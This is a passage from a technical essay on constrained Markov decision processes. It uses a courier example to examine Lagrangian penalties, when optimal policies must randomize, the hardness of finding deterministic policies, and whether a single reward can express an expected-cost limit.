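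The policy also has to be good for every multiplier that the update may produce. If the learned policy's Lagrangian value is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum at each $\lambda$, the derivation of the reward bound still works, with $\varepsilon$ as an additional loss. The feasibility argument is more fragile. If training covers only multipliers below 1.5, the fast route is best in every case used to train the courier's network, and the network may choose that route at every larger multiplier too. The multiplier would then rise for ever without changing the route.

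The proof of Theorem 1 suggests how wide the range should be. If some policy $g$ stays below a single limit by $C$, the dual function is close to its minimum only for multipliers up to

$$\frac{V^* - V_r(g) + \eta B^2/2}{C}.$$

Above this value, the multiplier moves closer to the optimum on average. For the courier with $\eta = 0.1$, the formula gives $1.5 + 0.45 = 1.95$, and one update can add at most 0.3, so training on multipliers up to 2.25 is enough. With several limits, the training range has one dimension per multiplier, so a network needs far more samples to cover it.

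A smaller step size $\eta$ brings the guaranteed reward closer to the optimum, but the agent takes longer to react. Starting from $\lambda = 0$, the courier has to build up an overrun of about $1.5/\eta$ before it first takes the slow route. Lowering $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens this phase from five fast trips to about 50. Starting from a multiplier found in simulation can shorten this phase without affecting the long-run guarantee, but if conditions change later, the agent again needs time to adjust the multiplier.

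Theorem 1 concerns only averages over unlimited time, so it guarantees nothing for short episodes. An agent that makes ten decisions and then stops may exceed the limit on all ten. An agent that serves many short episodes has to carry its multiplier over from one to the next. A courier that resets $\lambda$ to zero before each trip takes the fast route every time, at a cost of 4. If it keeps the multiplier, its average cost over many trips approaches the limit.

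## When randomization is unnecessary or unwanted

The two-route courier has to randomize because all its deliveries look the same. It should take the fast route for a quarter of them, but it has no basis for choosing which ones. Real deliveries differ, and the courier can use those differences to choose a route instead of randomizing.

Suppose the extra reward from the fast route, the gain, varies between deliveries. It is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 12, and the courier sees it before choosing a route. The average gain is still 6, the fast route still costs 4, the slow route still earns 4, and the limit on expected cost is still 1. The courier can therefore afford the fast route in a quarter of its deliveries, and should use it where the gain is highest, which means whenever the gain exceeds 9. Its expected reward is then

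$$4 + \frac{1}{12}\int_9^{12} g\,dg = 4 + 2.625 = 6.625.$$

This rule is deterministic, and no policy within the limit does better. A courier that ignored the gain and chose by the same coin toss as before would earn 5.5.

A fixed penalty now finds the optimal policy. With a penalty of λ, the fast route is worthwhile when the gain exceeds $4\lambda$, so the expected cost is

$$4\,\Pr(g > 4\lambda) = 4 - \tfrac43\lambda \qquad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 3.$$

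The cost falls continuously as λ rises and equals 1 at $\lambda = 2.25$. At this penalty, a tie occurs only when the gain is exactly 9, which has probability zero.

The less the gain varies, the more precisely an engineer has to set λ. If λ is too low by 0.01, the expected cost rises from 1 to about 1.013. If the gain varied only between 5.9 and 6.1, the right λ would be 1.5125, and the same error would raise the expected cost to 1.8. The gain must also vary continuously. With ten equally likely gains, the courier could go fast for the two highest at an expected cost of 0.8, but would need to flip a coin for the third highest to bring the cost up to 1.

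An adjustable action, like a varying gain, can make randomization unnecessary. Suppose again that every delivery is the same, but the courier can drive at any speed $u$ between 0 and 1, earning $4 + 6u$ at a cost of $4u^2$. The two extremes are the earlier slow and fast routes. Driving at half speed costs exactly 1 and earns 7, and a fixed penalty of 1.5 per unit of cost makes half speed the only maximizer. Randomizing between the extremes at the same average cost would earn only 5.5, because the cost grows with the square of speed while the reward grows linearly.

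### Problems without atoms

The varying gain is an instance of a general theorem. An MDP is atomless if no single state has a positive probability of being the start state or the next state, whatever the agent does. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove that in an atomless discounted MDP with bounded rewards and any finite number of bounded costs, every policy has a deterministic stationary counterpart with the same expected reward and costs. So if a constrained problem of this kind has an optimal policy, it has a deterministic one.

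In the courier example, a deterministic rule can match a randomized one. Going fast with probability 1/4, whatever the gain, has an expected cost of 1 and an expected reward of 5.5. Going fast exactly when the gain is between 4.5 and 7.5 gives the same expected cost and reward, since this happens in a quarter of deliveries and their average gain is 6. Dvoretzky and others had already proved such a result for problems with a single decision, using Lyapunov's theorem that the possible values of an atomless vector measure form a convex set. Feinberg and Piunovskiy had earlier extended it to many steps with policies that may depend on time, but removing that dependence required a much harder proof.

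In a finite MDP, by contrast, deterministic policies reach only finitely many points of the polygon.

Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, extend the result to unbounded rewards, which are common in economics. They assume compact action sets, continuity conditions, and a bound on how fast rewards can grow. In one of their examples, an agent consumes part of a resource each period and the rest regrows:

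$$s_{n+1} = s_n - a_n + \sqrt{s_n - a_n} + \xi_n.$$

Here $s_n$ is the stock, $a_n$ is the amount consumed, and $\xi_n$ is a random addition whose distribution has no atoms. The agent maximizes its discounted utility from consumption, while the authorities require the discounted sum of $\ln(s_n+1)$ to reach a threshold. If the distribution of the initial stock also has no atoms, some deterministic consumption rule is optimal.

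In a similar example without the random addition, the stock evolves deterministically, so the theorem doesn't apply. With $m$ limits, Feinberg and colleagues then guarantee only an optimal "chattering" policy, which randomizes over at most $m+1$ actions in each state. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that always starts in the same state.

These results show that a deterministic optimum exists, but not that a fixed penalty recovers it. Suppose the courier's gain is again always 6, but the courier has a thermometer whose reading is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 degrees. The temperature affects neither the gain nor the cost. The problem is now atomless, and "go fast below 5 degrees" is a deterministic optimum that earns 5.5, using the temperature in place of the coin. But each route's penalized reward is the same at every temperature, so a fixed penalty fails exactly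 as it did without the thermometer.

Feinberg and colleagues first prove that an optimal policy exists, possibly a randomized one, and then replace it with a deterministic policy that has the same values. They also note that, under additional assumptions, the Lagrangian approach represents the optimum as a mixture of up to $m+1$ deterministic policies, without singling out one of them.

A fixed penalty does work if ties have probability zero. Suppose some policy has a cost strictly below the limit and, at the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, no policy has a positive probability of reaching a state with two equally good actions. Then all policies that maximize $r - \lambda^* c$ take the same actions, except in cases of probability zero, so any of them is the constrained optimum. To prevent ties, random variation has to affect the comparison between actions, as the gain does and the temperature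 does not.

### Limits that hold in every run

Randomization also becomes unnecessary if the limit applies to each run separately. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the accumulated cost to stay within a budget at every moment of an episode, with probability one. They give the example of a car, which needs enough fuel on every trip, not just on average.

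Their Lemma 1 states that, under such a constraint, for any randomized policy there is a deterministic one whose accumulated cost is never higher and whose expected reward is at least as high. If a policy never exceeds the budget, every action it takes with positive probability, and everything that follows, must stay within the budget. At each possible history, the agent can therefore replace a random choice with whichever of these actions leads to the highest expected reward. This replacement can fail under an expected-cost limit, because a high-cost action may satisfy the limit only if the agent sometimes takes a low-cost one instead.

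The deterministic policy needs to know how much the agent has already spent. Suppose the courier makes two trips with a budget of 4. The fast route costs 0 or 4 with equal probability on the first trip, depending on traffic, and always costs 4 on the second. As before, a fast trip earns 10 and a slow one 4. A courier that observes its costs takes the fast route first, and takes it again only if the first trip cost nothing, which earns $10 + \tfrac12(10+4) = 17$ on average. A courier that doesn't observe its costs can take at most one fast trip without risking exceeding the budget, so it earns 14, even if it randomizes. McMahan and Zhu prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large even with one state, two actions and two steps.

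Fortunately, the agent does not need the full list of past costs, only their sum. McMahan and Zhu construct the possible pairs of state and accumulated cost forward from the start. In each pair they allow only actions whose cost cannot exceed the remaining budget. The result is an unconstrained MDP that any ordinary solver can handle, with no penalty to tune. (The penalties on accumulated cost described earlier serve a different purpose, since there the limit applies to expected cost.)

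The number of pairs can be huge, though. If the agent has to accept or reject a series of items, each with its own reward and cost, finding the best policy amounts to solving the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. With two budgets, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu's method runs in polynomial time when the costs have few digits relative to the size of the problem. For other cases, they offer approximations that may slightly exceed the budget.

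A policy can randomize and still meet a limit on the long-run average cost of each run. *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) studies this kind of limit, which must hold with probability one. The machine with a fuel limit of 0.25 units per step can meet it by running fast with probability 1/3 at each cool step, because the random choices average out in every run. It can also meet the limit without randomizing by repeating the cycle fast, rest, slow, slow, which uses one unit of fuel every four steps and earns the same average reward of 1.25. This cycle requires memory, as the monitoring schedule does.

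### Objections to limits on expected cost

A limit of 1 on the cost of each episode would rule out the courier's optimal policy, which incurs a cost of 4 in a quarter of its episodes. If the cost is physical damage, the people affected in those episodes do not benefit from the other three quarters. Making the policy deterministic does not answer this objection, because the deterministic courier that goes fast when the gain exceeds 9 also incurs a cost of 4 in a quarter of its episodes.

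*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a deterministic optimal plan accepts an expected cost above the limit after a bad sensor reading. A rover can drive through tunnel A, which has rocks with probability 0.5, or tunnel B, which has none but offers less reward. Rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10, and the limit on expected cost is 5. Before choosing, the rover gets a sensor reading that is correct with probability 0.8. The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 after a reading of "rocks" and 2 after a reading of "no rocks". The two readings are equally likely, so always entering A has an expected cost of exactly 5, which meets the limit. An optimal plan can therefore send the rover into A even after a reading of "rocks", although B is safe. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

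The example also shows that a constrained-optimal plan can stop being optimal when the agent reconsiders it. In a simplified version with explicit rewards, the original plan earns 12. If the rover solves the problem again after a bad reading, with the same limit of 5, it switches to B. Replanning lowers its expected reward below the 10 it could have earned by choosing a different first action.

Haviv's earlier example of a violation of Bellman's principle, from *On constrained Markov decision processes*, has the same structure. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives the numbers. From the start, the agent moves with equal probability to a state $y$ or to a region with no reward, where it spends 20 percent of its time in bad states. At $y$ it chooses between action $a$, which leads to \$10 per step, and action $b$, which leads to \$20 per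 step and 10 percent of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states may be at most 12.5 percent. Choosing $b$ would bring it to $\tfrac12(20 + 10) = 15$ percent, so an agent planning from the start has to choose $a$. But if the agent treats $y$ as a new start, $b$ is within the limit and pays twice as much.

Chong and colleagues reply that the plan remains optimal if the limit changes with the state. The no-reward region exceeds the limit by 7.5 percentage points and is as likely as $y$, so the agent has to stay 7.5 points below the limit at $y$. This leaves a residual limit of 5 percent, under which $a$ is still the right choice. They also prove that the same multipliers apply at every state the plan can reach, so the plan continues to maximize the penalized reward. Reconsidering the plan changes the choice only if the agent applies the original limit again.

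Chong and colleagues concede that this reply would probably not satisfy Haviv. An agent at $y$ knows that it will never enter the no-reward region, yet its limit depends on what would have happened there. Haviv's own solution is to apply the limit to each run. But no policy could satisfy that limit in his example, because half of the runs enter the no-reward region whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should cover only what the agent can control.

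Ho and colleagues propose a compromise between limiting the average cost over all runs and limiting the worst-case cost. At every point in a run, the cost so far plus the expected future cost must be within the limit. The rover may enter tunnel A after a good reading, when the expected cost is 2, but not after a bad one. It can still hit rocks by bad luck. A deterministic optimum exists again because each action must satisfy the limit separately, so a low-cost action cannot offset a high-cost one. For the two-route courier, this rule allows only the slow route, which reduces its reward from 5.5 to 4. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) constrains a measure of risk that stays consistent over time, and also obtains a plan for Haviv's example that the agent has no reason to change partway through.

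### Accountability and reproducibility

Other objections concern randomization itself. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári argues that it is hard to get people to accept randomization in many applications. If a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable for the result and whether anyone can reproduce or explain it. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and notes that predictable agents are easier to coordinate with.

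Szepesvári concedes that pseudorandom numbers help with reproducibility. If the operator stores the seed, an investigator can replay every decision. The replay shows that the coin came up "fast", but not why the courier should go fast on that delivery rather than another. A deterministic rule may not give a reason either. If the courier goes fast when the gain exceeds 9, the gain justifies each trip, but a rule of going fast below 5 degrees is as arbitrary as a coin flip.

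Stored seeds also guard against repeated draws. If an operator who dislikes a "slow" result tosses the coin once more, the probability of going fast rises from 1/4 to 7/16, and the expected cost rises to 1.75. This is difficult to detect from behaviour alone. An auditor would need about 300 deliveries to distinguish a courier that goes fast 30 percent of the time from one that does so 25 percent of the time, even with a tolerance of two standard errors.

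*Constrained discounted dynamic programming* describes optimal policies that stop randomizing at some step, so an agent that follows one of them has fewer coin tosses to record. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves a similar result for objectives and constraints that combine several discount factors.

Whether an expected-cost limit is appropriate depends mainly on whether costs can sensibly be added across episodes. If the courier's cost is fuel and the same company pays for all deliveries, only the total matters. Over 10,000 deliveries, the randomized courier uses 10,000 units on average, and its total typically differs from this by about 170 units, or 1.7 percent. Limiting every trip to a cost of 1 would reduce the reward from 5.5 to 4 per delivery, with little benefit to the company. Averaging is much harder to justify when a different person bears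 the cost each time, or when one high-cost episode does irreversible damage.

### The price of a deterministic policy

Requiring a deterministic policy may reduce the reward, and the best deterministic policy may be hard to compute. Suppose the courier serves one of three equally likely customers each day. The fast route has a different gain and cost for each customer, and the expected cost must not exceed 2.

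| Customer | Gain from the fast route | Cost of the fast route | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The best randomized policy always goes fast for A and goes fast for B with probability 2/3, for an expected gain of 13/3, or about 4.33. One can find it by ranking the customers by gain per unit of cost and working down the list until reaching the limit. The best deterministic policy goes fast for B and C but not for A, and gains 4. No fixed penalty produces this deterministic policy, because any penalty low enough to make B and C worthwhile makes A worthwhile too. A penalty between 2 and 2.25 selects A alone, for a gain of 3.

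With $n$ customers there are $2^n$ deterministic policies, and choosing the best one is again the knapsack problem. Randomizing turns it into the easy version, where items can be split.

Eugene Feinberg's *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) gives a different proof that finding an optimal deterministic stationary policy is NP-hard. It shows that the search for a Hamiltonian cycle, the round trip through all the towns in Szepesvári's proof, is a special case of this problem. A single limit is enough to make optimization hard, though Szepesvári used two to show that even feasibility is hard.

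With four towns and $\gamma = 1/2$, the discounted number of departures from home is $16/15$ for an agent that returns every four steps, $8/7$ for every three, $4/3$ for every two, and 1 for an agent that never returns. A deterministic policy therefore achieves exactly $16/15$ if and only if it traces a round trip through all four towns. If the problem requires a total of at least $16/15$ and rewards the agent for keeping it as low as possible, an algorithm that finds the best deterministic policy also determines whether such a trip exists.

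Randomizing avoids the difficulty because the agent no longer has to solve the puzzle. If the map allows it, the agent can follow a two-town loop with probability $1/5$ and otherwise never return. Its expected total is $\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac43 + \tfrac45 = 16/15$, whether or not a round trip through all the towns exists.

### Approximating the best deterministic policy

Finding an optimal deterministic policy is intractable for large problems unless P = NP, but one can look for a deterministic policy that is almost optimal. McMahan's algorithm is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, which means the user picks an error $\varepsilon$ and the running time grows polynomially with the problem size and $1/\varepsilon$.

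Ordinary dynamic programming fails here because how much the agent may spend in one state depends on how much it would spend in others. McMahan avoids this by reversing the roles of reward and cost. His algorithm asks for the lowest expected cost at which the agent can still collect a given expected reward $v$, which he calls a value demand. The demand becomes part of the state. In state $s$ with demand $v$, the agent chooses an action $a$ and also a new demand $v_{s'}$ for every possible next state, such that

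$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{s'} \ge v.$$

Once the agent has fixed these demands, each next state is a separate problem, so the algorithm can work backwards from the last step as usual. It then picks the highest initial demand whose lowest cost is within the limit.

For the three customers, a demand of 4 means the demands for A, B and C must average at least 4. Demanding 0 for A and 6 for each of B and C achieves this at the lowest expected cost, which is 2. The next higher gain a deterministic policy can achieve is 5, which requires going fast for A and either B or C and has an expected cost of $7/3$. The best demand within the limit is therefore 4.

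The agent could split a demand among the next states in exponentially many ways. McMahan treats this like a knapsack problem, going through the next states one at a time and keeping only the lowest-cost choice for each partial sum of demands. The algorithm rounds these sums to a grid to limit how many there are. Because it rounds rewards and not costs, the resulting policy still respects the cost limit, and the rounding error affects only the reward.

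The scheme requires a cost that the algorithm can compute recursively, over both time steps and possible next states. It can handle expected cost and budgets that must hold in every run, either at the end or throughout. It cannot handle limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, for which even approximation is provably hard, or combinations of two or more constraints that it can handle individually. McMahan presents it for fixed-length episodes and extends it to discounted problems.

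McMahan's deterministic policies may depend on the history, while Feinberg's problem allows only policies that depend on the current state. An agent with memory could return home after exactly four steps without visiting every town, for example by going back and forth between two other towns, so McMahan's scheme does not find approximate round trips. Memory can also raise the achievable reward, because the agent can use earlier random events as coin tosses. Memory does not help in the example with three customers, where the agent makes its only decision as soon as it knows the customer.

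Yu and colleagues cite two other papers by McMahan, on the approximability of constrained reinforcement learning in general and on equilibria under anytime constraints. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses gradient steps instead of a table of demands. Its convergence proof requires a specific relation between the learning rates for the policy and the multiplier.

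## Whether a single reward can express a cost limit

A fixed penalty is one way to combine reward and cost. An engineer could instead use any other reward $u(s,a)$ on the same states and actions, such as one that adds a bonus for certain actions in certain states. A different reward helps in some problems, but not when the optimal policy has to randomize.

### Every reward has a deterministic optimum

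The proof that an unconstrained MDP has a deterministic optimal policy uses only the fact that the reward depends on the current state and action. It therefore applies to every $u$. Some deterministic policy $g$ satisfies

$$V_u(g) \ge V_u(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

so no reward ranks a randomized policy strictly above all deterministic ones.

A single reward $u$ can still make a randomized policy $\pi^*$ optimal in a discounted problem, but only in a tie with deterministic policies. In every state $\pi^*$ visits, each action it takes with positive probability must be a best action under $u$, since otherwise $\pi^*$ could gain by dropping that action. A deterministic policy that picks any one of these actions in each state is therefore also optimal under $u$. If the constrained problem requires randomization, every such deterministic policy either exceeds the cost limit or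 earns less of the original reward than $\pi^*$.

For the courier with two routes and a limit of 1, going fast with probability $1/4$ is optimal under $u$ only if $u$ gives both routes the same reward, in which case every policy is optimal. Letting the reward also depend on the next state doesn't help, because only its average over next states affects the expected total. Changing the discount factor doesn't help either.

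For deterministic policies, an arbitrary reward can do more than a fixed penalty. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that every stationary deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. One such reward is 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. With four routes and a limit of 1, the best deterministic policy is the back street, which no fixed penalty selects. A reward of 1 for the back street and 0 for the other routes makes it the only optimum, but an engineer has to find the policy before writing this reward.

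### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári distinguishes two readings. One is advice to researchers that the field will progress fastest if they concentrate on problems with one objective. The other, narrower reading is that a single reward function suffices for any problem we want an agent to solve.

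Szepesvári argues that constrained MDPs conflict with the narrower reading, because one cannot in general recast them as MDPs with the same states and actions. He concludes that the hypothesis appears limiting when the original problem constrains expected totals. He still accepts the research advice, since good methods for a single reward are also useful as parts of methods for constrained problems.

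Whether a reward "expresses" a goal depends on what counts as a goal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task that a designer might want to convey to a learning agent: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they prove that there are tasks that no reward defined on the current state and action can convey.

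In one example from Abel and colleagues, Bob has two actions in each of two states, and Alice accepts only the two policies that choose different actions in the two states. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes both actions optimal in each state, so the two policies she rejects are optimal too. The courier's tie has the same cause. However, Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies and refer readers to Szepesvári for constrained MDPs, so their theorem does not settle whether a reward can express a cost limit.

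If Bob only has to stay within a single cost limit, Alice can convey the task in the weaker of the two senses, which requires only that every acceptable policy score higher than every unacceptable one. The reward $-c$ scores every policy within the limit above every policy that exceeds it. The difficulty arises when Bob must also earn as much reward as possible within the limit.

Skalse and Abate treat this combined task as a ranking of all policies, including randomized ones. Policies within the limit rank above those that exceed it and are ordered by expected reward, highest first. Policies that exceed the limit are ordered by expected cost, lowest first. They prove that no reward on the same states and actions reproduces this ranking, except in three degenerate cases: every policy is within the limit, no policy has a cost below it, or ranking policies by reward gives the same order as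 ranking them by low cost.

This standard is much stricter than requiring only the correct optimal policy. With four routes and a cost limit of 2, a fixed penalty of 1 gives the correct optimal policy but gets the ranking wrong.

| Route | Cost | Reward | Rank under the limit | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Back street | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Slow | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
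| Fast | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Another reward could rank these four routes correctly, but no reward could also rank all the randomized policies correctly. Suppose the courier usually takes the medium route but takes the fast one with a small probability. This policy exceeds the limit, so it should rank below "always slow". But any reward that ranks the medium route above the slow one also ranks this policy above "always slow" if the probability is small enough.

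Skalse and Abate justify their standard by noting that a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies it might produce. That is a good reason to consider more than the best policy, but it is less clear that anyone wants the ranking to drop so sharply at the cost limit. A designer may well prefer a courier that incurs a cost of 2.001 and earns 9 to one that incurs no cost and earns 4.

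The proof uses a more general theorem. If a ranking depends only on several expected totals and some reward reproduces it, then a weighted sum of the original rewards reproduces it too. So with one reward and one cost, only fixed penalties need checking, including those with unusual signs. The theorem does not apply to the reward that singles out the back street, because that reward's ranking depends on more than expected reward and cost. Taking the slow, medium and fast routes with probabilities $5/8$, $1/4$ and $1/8$ has the same expected reward (6) and expected cost (1) as the back street, but that reward gives the mixture 0 and the back street 1.

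Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to a result in welfare economics by John Harsanyi (1955). He showed that if a group and all its members maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Here reward and cost correspond to the members' utilities.

### The axiom that a cost limit violates

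Expected-utility theory explains why no cleverer reward will do. A policy for the two-route courier is a lottery over two outcomes, fast ($F$) and slow ($S$). Let $Q$ be the lottery that gives $F$ with probability $1/4$ and $S$ otherwise. Under a limit of 1, $Q$ is better than $S$, which earns less, and $S$ is better than $F$, which exceeds the limit. But for any utility function,

$$u(Q) = \tfrac14 u(F) + \tfrac34 u(S) \le \max\{u(F),\, u(S)\},$$

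so nobody who maximizes expected utility can strictly prefer $Q$ to both of its components.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries have an expected-utility representation exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that any two lotteries be comparable, and transitivity rules out cycles. The courier's ranking satisfies both. Independence requires that $A$ be at least as good as $B$ if and only if a mixture of $A$ with a third lottery $C$ is at least as good as a mixture of $B$ with $C$ in the same proportion.

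The courier's preferences violate independence. The courier prefers $S$ to $F$. If each is given weight $1/4$ in a mixture with $S$ at weight $3/4$, the mixture containing $F$ is $Q$, and the other is just $S$. Independence would therefore require the courier to prefer $S$ to $Q$, but the courier prefers $Q$. A fast trip alone exceeds the limit, but a $1/4$ chance of one is acceptable because the slow trips keep the average cost within the limit.

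The fourth axiom, continuity, also fails. It requires that if $Q$ is better than $S$ and $S$ is better than $F$, some mixture of $Q$ and $F$ is exactly as good as $S$. But $Q$ already uses the whole limit, so adding any chance of $F$ exceeds it and makes the mixture worse than $S$. Continuity fails only because the limit is strict. If the designer instead deducts 3 for each unit of expected cost above 1, then $Q$, $S$ and $F$ are worth 5.5, 4 and 1, and going fast half of the time, which is a mixture of $Q$ and $F$, is worth exactly 4. Continuity then holds, but independence still fails because $Q$, a mixture of $S$ and $F$, is still better than both.

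*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses these axioms to determine when the hypothesis holds. It describes a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. It adds a fifth axiom to the four, which requires that putting the same first step in front of two histories multiply the difference in their values by a discount from 0 to 1 that may depend on the step. The main theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if a reward on single steps, with such a discount, represents it.

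They also show with a small example that constrained MDPs can violate independence and continuity. (The continuity part contains a slip, since it treats a history as infeasible when the independence part needs that history to be feasible. The courier example violates continuity without this problem.) On their account, whether the hypothesis holds depends on whether the goal satisfies the axioms, and an expected-cost limit need not satisfy them.

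One can defend the limit by rejecting independence, which economists long regarded with suspicion. Bowling and colleagues reply that constrained MDPs also violate a weaker requirement that is harder to give up. Under this requirement, which they call sequential consistency, the better continuation of a history must remain better when that history becomes certain. Suppose the courier tosses its biased coin and gets "fast". Before the toss, the better plan was to go fast after this result. If the result had been certain from the start, going slow would have been better. The preferred action therefore depends on what the courier would have done after a result that did not occur. Haviv objected to the same dependence in his example.

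### Enlarging the state

The hypothesis does not specify what the state must contain, and a defender of the hypothesis can use this freedom. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does and sends the agent its reward. The designer's own state may include a small machine that keeps track of the past.

Suppose the courier sees a random number between 0 and 1 before each trip. Give a reward of 1 for going fast when the number is below $1/4$ and for going slow otherwise, and 0 for the opposite choices. Apart from events of probability zero, this reward has only one optimal policy. Its average cost is 1 and it earns an average of 5.5 under the original reward, so a single reward produces the constrained optimum. In the monitoring problem, adding one bit of memory and rewarding each move in the six-step schedule also produces the constrained optimum.

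These rewards describe a solution. The number $1/4$ is the limit divided by the cost of the fast route. If roadworks raise that cost to 5, the instruction "keep expected cost at or below 1" would not need changing, but the same reward would still make the courier go fast a quarter of the time, at an expected cost of 1.25. Abel and colleagues prove a related result, that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Bowling and colleagues object more generally to defining goals by behaviour, because an agent then has little left to compute beyond carrying out the policy it was given.

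Adding memory to the state does not make the original preference satisfy independence. If a preference satisfies the first four axioms, one can always define the reward for a step as the amount by which it increases the utility of the history. The fifth axiom is needed only to make this reward depend on the latest step alone. This memory can therefore make up for a failure of the fifth axiom, but a reward on complete histories still requires the other four.

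Bowling and colleagues illustrate such a repair with an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a reward of 0 or 1, and loses reward in proportion to the variance of its total. If the penalty is large, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, which requires memory. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom, but a variance penalty also violates independence. At a penalty of 4 per unit of variance, a certain total of 1 is better than a certain total of 0, but a fair coin toss between them is worth $\tfrac12 - 4\cdot\tfrac14 = -\tfrac12$, which is worse than a certain 0. Here too, enlarging the state lets a reward produce the right behaviour, but the reward still doesn't represent the preference.

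Adding the multiplier to the state avoids writing the solution into the reward. But in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, the limit affects behaviour only through the update rule, and the deployed agent treats each multiplier as permanent instead of maximizing a sum of rewards over time. The method as they run it therefore does not support the hypothesis.

A defender could go further and make the update rule part of the environment. The state is then the pair $(s,\lambda)$, and the agent plans for changes in $\lambda$ while maximizing the long-run average of $r - \lambda(c-d)$. Write $x_k$ for the overrun in step $k$, and update after every step. Squaring the update rule and adding up, as in the proof of Theorem 1, gives

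$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (r_k - \lambda_k x_k) \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} r_k + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} x_k^2 - \frac{\lambda_K^2 - \lambda_0^2}{2\eta},$$

with equality if the multiplier is never cut off at zero. If the agent kept exceeding the limit at a steady rate, $\lambda_K$ would grow in proportion to $K$ and the last term in proportion to $K^2$, which would outweigh any reward. An optimal agent therefore keeps its long-run average cost within the limit. The middle term is a small unintended bonus for costs far from the limit in either direction. For the courier with $\eta = 0.1$, it raises the average in the four-trip cycle from 5.5 to 5.65 without making any other behaviour better.

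This is a single reward, defined on a larger state, that enforces a cost limit. The penalty that Yu and colleagues place on accumulated overrun has a similar effect. But both hold each long run to the limit, whereas the original problem limits an average over runs. A courier that makes only one trip has to choose before the multiplier can change, so for any starting multiplier, some deterministic choice is again optimal. The designer also still has to supply $d$, now as part of the rule for updating the state.

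### Pricing the harm instead

One can also concede that a reward cannot express an expected-cost limit but argue that nobody should want such a limit. If each unit of cost does a known amount of damage, the designer can subtract that damage from the reward and drop the limit, and the agent then has no reason to randomize.

The courier example shows how a cost limit differs from a fixed penalty. With two routes and a limit of 1, the optimal multiplier is 1.5, so the courier gives up 1.5 units of reward to avoid the last unit of cost. When the medium route opens, the optimal multiplier rises to 2.5, although a unit of cost does no more damage than before. If that damage is equivalent to losing 2 units of reward, the courier should always take the slow route in the first case and always take the medium route in the second. A fixed penalty of 2 produces both policies, but the limit rules out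 the second because its cost is 2.

Damage may also grow more than proportionally with the total, as when many deliveries pollute the same river. A reward that depends on the accumulated total can express this, and over thousands of trips it can lead to nearly the same behaviour as a limit. The same is true of a limit imposed by a regulator, because regulators can check only actual totals, and a fine for an actual total above the limit is also a reward that depends on the history.

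The defence is weakest where nobody knows what price to put on the damage. Abel and colleagues quote Littman and others on the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". A designer may be able to state an acceptable average amount of scuffing but not a price for it. The limit is then a practical way to specify the task, even if it would describe the designer's values poorly.

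In *Reward Is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) argued more broadly that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, quote their claim that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions usually do not generalize, and they argue that a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

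Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations miss some of the best trade-offs, which lie in concave parts of the boundary of what is achievable. This is true for deterministic policies such as the back street. If the agent may randomize, the boundary has no concave parts, but a weighting that makes a point inside an edge optimal scores every point on that edge equally. The claim about risk also holds only with a larger state. Skalse and Abate prove that for discount factors of at least $1/2$, no new reward on the same states and actions has a total that equals, on every trajectory, a standard risk-averse utility of the original total.

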